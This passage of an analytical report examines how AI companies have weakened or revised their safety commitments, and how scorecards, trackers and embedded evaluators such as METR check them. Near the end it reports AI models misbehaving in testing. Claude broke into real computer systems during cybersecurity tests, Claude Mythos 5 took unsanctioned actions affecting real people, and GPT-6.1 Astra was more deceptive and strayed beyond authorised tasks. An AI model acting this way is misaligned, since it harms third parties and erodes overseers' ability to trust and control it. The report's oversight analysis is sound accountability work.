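OpenAI's 2025 revision was the most one-sided of the larger revisions, strengthening only two of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The revised version keeps only a clause on outside testing that leaves the decision to OpenAI. The twelve-item changelog doesn't mention this change, nor does it mention a footnote under which smaller or modified versions of a safe enough model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Stelling and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had also dropped a team effort to identify new kinds of risk, although OpenAI had acknowledged in the old framework that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete.

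OpenAI did list a more controversial change in its changelog. The company may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Meta announced its most visible change. For a model that reached Meta's "high" risk threshold, the old rule was "Do not release", and the new one is "Deploy with mitigations". The two policies differ less than these labels suggest. The old one also required Meta to reduce the risk to "moderate", and the new one allows release only with strong evidence that Meta has done so. The main change is that not releasing the model is no longer the default.

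By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with an edited file still labeled version 1.1. According to Zhu, the original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, while the replacement covered only models that exceed them. Deleting a few words made Meta's policy narrower than the Seoul definition of frontier AI, which also includes models that only match the most advanced.

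### Why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause over successive versions of its safety policy. In the first version, in 2023, it committed to pausing whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. In version 2.0, a year later, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards weren't ready. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It kept a narrower promise to pause training until version 3.0.

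Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional, though many people understood it as binding. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. From version 2.0 onwards, the company could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

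Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in 2026. The first was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't finish before newer models were out. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

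The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a franker account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He saw no way to protect Anthropic's models against state-backed attackers in the time available, except by pausing or doing something almost as drastic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He also worried that the old policy distorted risk assessment, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences. He saw the revision mainly as "learning from design flaws", and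 accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was unconditional.

Williams and Freund object that a public promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been convincing evidence that the danger was real, and might have led governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is high but releases the model anyway will not, they say, have the same effect. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if the problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

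In response to the point about signalling, Karnofsky argues that a pause works as an alarm only if the evidence of danger is convincing. He expects that for a long time companies will be unable to show whether the risk is low or high, and that a pause during that period would look like a false alarm.

Despite their objections, Williams and Freund ended up with a fairly positive view of version 3.0. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to leave the promise in place and later use the escape clause. This is a good argument for preferring version 3.0 to version 2.2, but it also implies that Anthropic had spent more than two years getting credit for a promise it was unlikely to keep.

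Anthropic retained two promises to delay. The first applies if it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, and lasts until it loses that lead or has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second applies if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that most worries Anthropic.

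Other companies had already tied their policies to competitors' behaviour, including OpenAI and DeepMind in 2025. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures its risk against the others, one company's lower standards will lower the standard for all of them. But a company that keeps fixed limits may lose ground to one that has none, and no single company's policy can solve that problem.

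### Telling learning from retreat

Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that any change is bad. That is reasonable for people who can see a company's internal evidence. Outsiders usually can't, so they have to rely on indirect signs, none of which is conclusive.

A change is easier to accept as a lesson from experience when the company gives a specific reason for it. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of full testing from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It explained in the changelog that the shorter interval had forced staff to run tests frequently at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. The new commitment is weaker as written, but this is the kind of problem a company could only discover by trying. DeepMind's replacement of three named councils with an unnamed "function" is much harder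 to explain as a lesson from experience.

Of all the revisions here, xAI's looks most like a retreat, partly because of its timing. Its draft framework had specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August, xAI published its final framework without the thresholds. The company could have had a good reason for dropping them, such as a belief that the tests were poor measures of danger, but it published no explanation.

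A policy change can also have a plausible justification and still come at a suspicious time. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights from employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process them. The company published a redline and argued that the main danger at that level came from many people tricking the model into helping them, and that theft by a few insiders would add little. The argument is plausible, but it would have been just as good a year earlier, when accepting it would have saved Anthropic no work. Karnofsky later gave a different reason from the one in the changelog, writing that protecting against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time the company had.

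The pause commitment is a similar case on a larger scale. Anthropic gave it up before reaching the thresholds where it would have been hardest to keep, and Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. So the company acted before it was about to break the promise, but after keeping it had begun to look difficult. It was both learning what it could achieve and retreating from what it had promised. The new version limits Anthropic's behaviour less than the old one did, and Anthropic is unusually open about this in the text.

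It also matters whether outsiders can check what replaced the old commitment. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report has appeared within six months, but nobody outside Anthropic could easily have established that it should have paused under the old commitment. Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it, and will keep old editions online. Zhu's archive already has two editions, from February and July 2026, so outsiders can start to test this promise.

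Readers can't compare every version of Anthropic's compliance framework, which took over some of the old security commitments. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the files.

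## Repeated scorecards and public trackers

Most readers are more likely to see a scorecard than to compare two versions of a safety policy line by line. In a scorecard, researchers grade many companies at once and repeat the exercise every year or so. Two of the best-known AI scorecards are the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index. Neither mainly measures whether companies keep their promises. Both recorded lower average scores in their latest editions, but a large part of each drop comes from changes in which companies the researchers graded.

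### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that companies adapt for many products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure how much the developers of these models tell the public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

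A company earns a point for disclosing something, whatever the disclosure shows. For example, it can earn the point for carbon emissions by publishing its figure, even if that figure is very high.

The researchers score each company on one flagship model, starting from a report that answers all 100 questions. In 2025 seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 89% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent each company its draft scores and let it correct or add to its answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into dealing with the researchers.

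| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average score | Same six companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' own search | 37 | 36 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports by all the companies | 58 | 54 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Reports by seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 | 43 |

The last column shows the average score of the six companies in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any two editions differ in their indicators, how they gathered information, or both.

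The average score rose from 37 to 58 on the same indicators, but the researchers had changed how they collected the information. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to write reports, whereas a year earlier the team had searched for public information itself. All 14 companies disclosed something new in the process, which added 14.2 points to the average. Without those points, the average would have been about 44, a rise of 7 points instead of 21.

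AI21 Labs' score for the same model, Jurassic-2, rose from 25 to 75. The public benefited because the researchers published the reports. But the company disclosed much of the information on request, so its score is weak evidence of what it would have published unprompted.

It's also unclear whether a poor grade in 2023 pushed companies to improve. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier case where public grading apparently did. In 2017 researchers found that three face recognition systems worked much worse for some demographic groups than others. A year later those three had narrowed the gaps, while two systems new to the audit had gaps as large as the first three originally had. In the 2024 transparency index, however, the six new companies scored only about one point less than the eight returning ones. So the request for a report probably mattered more than the earlier grade, although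 the new companies had all volunteered and may already have been unusually open.

### How much of the 2025 fall remains

The average fell from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The team announced this under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline", and Stanford HAI's article mentions the change of criteria only briefly. Nine companies have scores for both years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
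|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

(Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit their published average.)

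The average for this fixed panel fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the published drop. The other 11.1 points come from companies joining and leaving the index. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored for the first time, averaged 21.5 and lowered the 2025 average by 8.5 points. The five developers that left had averaged 62.6, and their absence accounts for the remaining 2.6 points.

Part of the 6.1-point decline may come from a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own in both years, the average fell only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. That figure probably understates the decline, because a company that stops writing a report may also be getting more secretive in general.

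Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025, but in so small a sample, IBM's 31-point gain makes the average fall much smaller. Without IBM, the average fall is 10.8 points. The most relevant group for safety commitments is probably Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. All five scored lower, by an average of 11.2 points, though Meta accounts for more than half of their combined decline.

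### What the new criteria still hide

Comparing the same companies in both years doesn't remove the effect of the new indicators, because the researchers deliberately made some of them stricter. In 2024 a company got a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for in the last stages of development. A company that published the same information in both years could lose that point.

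Other indicators became easier to satisfy. For example, a company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can now get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. Readers can't tell from the totals whether the changes lowered a typical company's score, or by how much.

The flagship models changed too. The researchers scored Mistral in 2024 on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, whose weights are private. Mistral's score for the data, computing power and other resources used to build its model fell from 15 to zero. The public lost information about Mistral's leading product, but the drop came with a change in business strategy and doesn't necessarily mean the company became less open about any given model.

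The fairest comparison would cover only the nine companies and the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues examined how disclosures changed in this smaller set but did not calculate a score for it. They give examples of information that companies stopped publishing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta disclosed how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but only the type of chip and the total hours for Llama 4. Stricter scoring can't explain these losses, but they mostly concern commercial secrets rather than the safety tests that companies promised to report.

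Whenever the team changes its indicators, it could score the same companies in the same year using both the old and new lists. The difference between the two scores would show how many points the new list adds or removes.

Participation is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the average score, since it doesn't depend on the indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The team contacted more companies in 2025, including several that had never taken part. Of the 14 that wrote a report in 2024, seven did so again. The team had asked at least four of the other seven (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI), though some of the seven may have left the field.

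None of these companies had promised to take part, so they broke no commitment by declining. Some of their excuses were weak, though. One company said this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

The total score is also a poor guide to safety promises because most of the 100 indicators concern other things, such as water use and the number of users. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but on a strict count it is one of the Seoul signatories that never published a safety framework. A few indicators are much closer to the promises. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Seven disclosed thresholds at which they would treat a risk as too high. Repeating these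 indicators unchanged would track safety commitments better than repeating the total.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more directly about safety, and its criteria have been more stable. The Winter 2025 edition, which covers evidence up to November 2025, used 35 indicators. The institute kept all of them and added two for the Summer 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to June 2026.

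The institute's staff collect public documents and send the companies a survey. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Reviewers grade only the areas they know and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them for each area, and then averages the six areas to get the overall score. The grades are meant to reflect fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

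| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Only in 2026 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | Neither time |
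| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Only in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – | Not in 2026 |

The average score across all companies fell from 1.56 to 1.27. For the eight companies in both editions, it fell to 1.39, so adding Mistral accounts for about two-fifths of the drop. Most of the rest comes from xAI and DeepSeek. The other six companies fell by an average of only 0.04, which is too little to call a trend.

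The letter grades exaggerate some of these changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and kept its C. In one passage of the Summer 2026 report, the institute still gives OpenAI a C+.

The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, do not seem to have caused the fall in scores. Both belong to the area called "current harms", where four of the eight companies got a better grade than before and two got a worse one. Converted to numbers, the companies' average grade in that area rose slightly, from 1.36 to 1.44. The average fell in three other areas, where the institute added no indicators: risk assessment (from 1.70 to 1.11), governance (from 1.50 to 1.09) and information sharing (from 2.01 to 1.71).

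### Who answered and who graded

Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The same number answered for the previous edition, so the count alone doesn't show that Meta has started answering and xAI has stopped. The institute notes that this was the first time xAI had failed to respond since the index began.

A company that doesn't answer the survey can lose points even if its conduct stays the same. Taking part is one of the indicators, and 16 of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, which many companies don't publish. xAI's governance grade fell from D to F after it stopped answering, and Meta's rose from D to D+ after it started. These changes are consistent with the survey affecting the grades, but they don't prove that it does. Z.ai's governance grade also fell from D to F, even though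 it answered both times.

The panel also changed. Six reviewers worked on both editions, two left and one joined. If the new member graded every company one full letter lower than a departing member would have, the average for the panel of seven would fall by about 0.14 points, almost the whole decline among the eight companies. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute could resolve the question by publishing the average grades of the six returning reviewers, without their names.

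Changes to the list of companies may soon affect the average again. The institute chooses companies partly by their models' ranking on a public leaderboard. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute made its 2026 selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition. If DeepSeek drops out and the other companies' scores stay the same, the average will rise from 1.27 to 1.38.

### Higher grades for weaker promises

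One of the institute's main findings in 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. A reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

The higher grades are defensible because reviewers were judging whole documents, and they credited Anthropic with detailed risk thresholds and outside review of its risk reports. A framework can improve overall even if the company drops its strictest promise. But someone who used the grades to check whether Anthropic was keeping its commitments would conclude that things had improved.

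This problem affects any scorecard that grades companies against a general standard of good practice. Such a scorecard can show that a company's practices are poor, or better than a rival's. To detect decay in a commitment, researchers have to compare the company's practices with its own earlier promise. The AI Safety Index also covers things no company promised in 2023 or 2024, such as endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

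### A baseline for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the promises they had made, taking the wording of the 30 indicators directly from the White House commitments. At the end of 2024, the 16 signatories averaged 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They were then the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety.

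The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, though some may protect their weights well without saying so. Wang and colleagues think the promise made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

These scores don't show a trend, because nobody has repeated the study. The 2024 average could be a decline from 2023 or an improvement on it. Scoring the companies again on the same indicators would show whether they have improved or declined since 2024.

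Even a second round of scores would need careful interpretation. The weight security score rests on three indicators for each of 16 companies, or 48 judgements, of which about eight were positive. If one company that had scored zero published a page covering all three indicators, the average would rise by six percentage points, whether or not its security had improved.

Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that eight of their 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, a better result than in the earlier study. They attribute this partly to their own index, which had led some companies to publish the information for the first time. The two studies share only six companies and used different criteria, so comparing them can't show how much disclosure increased. But the results suggest that repeatedly asking companies for the same information can get them to disclose it.

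Better search tools could also raise companies' scores even if their behavior hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues supplemented their search with Perplexity, an AI search engine. A team repeating the work today would have stronger tools and probably find documents that the first team missed. The team could correct for this by searching again for material from before 2025 and rescoring the baseline.

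A simpler solution would be for companies to supply the evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report publicly, for instance six months after signing, on what they have done about each promise. Researchers could then compare one report with the next instead of searching hundreds of web pages.

### Trackers that stop

Scorecards appear at intervals, while trackers are websites that their owners update as companies publish or change things. Besides METR's list of safety frameworks, the main ones are:

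- SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety frameworks, from the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues.
- The Watchtower, The Midas Project's log of changes to AI companies' policies.
- AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's assessment of what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks.
- AISafetyClaims, a second site by Stein-Perlman, on companies' claims about safety.

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI's ratings were current as of July 2026, but AISafetyClaims had last been updated on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, about ten months earlier. Companies revised six safety frameworks in 2026, so anything on the last two sites about those frameworks describes older versions, including the Anthropic policy that still had a promise to pause.

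The same person ran both sites, which probably explains why updates stopped within two weeks of each other. A tracker with one maintainer can end because that person changes jobs, runs out of money or decides the work is no longer worth the time. The dates don't show which of these, if any, happened here.

When a tracker stops, other projects that use its data can be left with more work. The institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in its own index, and for the 2026 edition its staff had to add the research published since the record was last updated.

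If a site that rates companies stops for a year, someone else can usually read the same published policies and produce new ratings. A log of changes is much harder to restart, because nobody can recover the text of a replaced web page unless someone saved it. Wang and colleagues found that companies often take old documents off their websites.

A gap in a log is also easy to misread. If the Watchtower had no entries for a company for six months, that could mean the company changed nothing or that nobody looked. A tracker can avoid this by showing when someone last checked each document as well as when the document last changed.

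Saving copies is one of the easier parts of the work, and it lets others continue a project after it ends. The Stanford team publishes the companies' reports along with its criteria. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the survey answers in long appendices, and it linked to an archived copy of the leaderboard it used to select companies. Another group could therefore regrade most of the evidence, though it couldn't see how each reviewer had voted.

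### Money and independence

None of these projects is fully independent. The Stanford centre that runs the transparency index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM ranked first in the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and say they did not affect the scores. Readers can check IBM's answers themselves, which is better protection than that assurance. One of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and another researcher reviewed his contributions.

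The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its panel includes the president of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Both have little reason to flatter AI companies, but a company could fairly say that they aren't neutral about whether voluntary commitments are enough.

Scorecards can also depend on each other. For safety frameworks, the institute takes its indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel does only the grading. If both give a company's framework a low grade, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

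Labour is probably the biggest obstacle to keeping such projects going. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. The clinical trials tracker needs far less work because every trial is in one registry with the same fields. AI companies publish their promises and results in blog posts, PDFs and web pages with no common format, so someone has to read them.

AI could take over some of the reading. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that hadn't written reports, and compared its findings with their own. For the average company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on eight indicators, but found information they had missed on 13. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts still had to check everything.

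A small tracker may work best if software saves pages and flags changes while a person decides which changes matter. The tracker would then be less likely to stop because its owner is busy. However, this raises another question about independence, because the agent that Wan and colleagues used ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was one of the six companies it investigated.

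## Checking company conduct from the inside

Scorecards and trackers rely on what companies publish, but companies carry out most of their safety promises out of public view. A company may write in a system card that it tested a model before release, but the evidence is in its internal test logs and emails. If staff skipped a test or left a safeguard switched off, the published documents would look the same unless the company admitted it.

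Sometimes even the company doesn't know that its safeguards have a gap. A blog post about Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it led the company to judge the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had thought. During those eleven months, an outsider comparing Anthropic's policy with its system cards would have found nothing wrong.

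Inspection can uncover problems even before the inspectors read anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

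### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, with different access each time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts and internal documents, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

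In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how staff used the model. One answer may not have mattered much, but readers of the published summary could not have noticed the mistake. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

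The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. That is an uncomfortable reason to agree, because models keep getting more capable and the company's promises are largely about safeguards.

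They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Based on examples missing from the public version, they concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This illustrates a problem Mowshowitz raises in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that readers of the public version have to presume Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst. However, Anthropic allowed METR to publish its less favourable view.

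The review was still a limited check. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, a fuller version of the company's own account, which they did not compare with logs. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after showing Anthropic the text.

METR had far more access for its next review, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Of all METR's findings, this one comes closest to testing a commitment, though METR did not find that Anthropic had broken one.

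Readers can't easily judge this for themselves. METR disclosed in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for this subject. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

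### Who controls the inspectors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators' role would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), so it kept its promise of access within about a month. OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

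| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | A broad role that Anthropic outlined, with access close to that of its own risk team | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |

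Anthropic's terms look better for checking promises in general, since an evaluator with a broad role can pursue a problem into any area. Under OpenAI's terms, a promise outside the agreed scope may go unchecked. But OpenAI has four organisations with different skills. For example, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish.

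These arrangements go further than the outside testing that companies have used for years. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders use their own methods to test early versions of its models. A tester can find out how a model responds to a request for help with a cyberattack, but not whether the company followed its own procedure before releasing the model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

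An outside evaluator's usefulness depends heavily on how the company uses its right to redact. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a lot. Such extensive redactions are hard to call "narrow" unless the word refers to the reason for a cut rather than its size. But METR had the right to disclose that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on them, which protects readers from undisclosed cuts. An evaluator without that right would be much less useful.

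Before Anthropic announced the terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not do the job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

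METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. In its three reviews from May to November, METR faulted the evidence twice and questioned a threshold once. It also agreed each time that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right, or METR may have been inclined to trust it, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners. The team's size is also a constraint, because six people can read only a tiny fraction of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched by machine.

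### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team broke up in May 2024, when its two leaders left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips (Kahn, 2024). One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

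Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

The reply makes the promise easier to keep, because ordinary safety work on commercial products could count towards the 20%. The 2023 announcement had a much narrower purpose, aligning superintelligence, but it was unclear whether OpenAI meant a fifth of its 2023 capacity throughout the four years or a total that it could deliver at any time before July 2027. On the second reading, the company has not yet missed its deadline.

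An inspector could settle most of this with three pieces of internal information: how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts as safety work, and how many chip-hours each has used. The reports about the team are good evidence that OpenAI did not treat the promise the way its staff had understood it, but without that information nobody outside the company can say how large the shortfall was.

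### Access for Britain's AI institute

The companies' promise to let governments test models before release has gone better than first seemed likely. In April 2024, when most major developers had yet to give Britain's institute this access, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. His point is fair when the testing window is short and just before a launch, but the companies knew their release schedules when they made the promise.

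By 2025 OpenAI had begun to provide more. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company listed the British and American institutes among the outside organisations it had worked with, and said it had given third-party assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. The British institute described its tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). At least some companies therefore started late but then kept the promise, so their compliance improved over time.

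The value of this access depends on how long the testers have, which version they get and whether they can publish what they find. In an encouraging example of publication, the British institute reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. This was eleven weeks before Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was also disclosing a problem with its own methods, because it had deliberately connected the test to the internet, a practice it has since stopped.

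### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said publicly that this was because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

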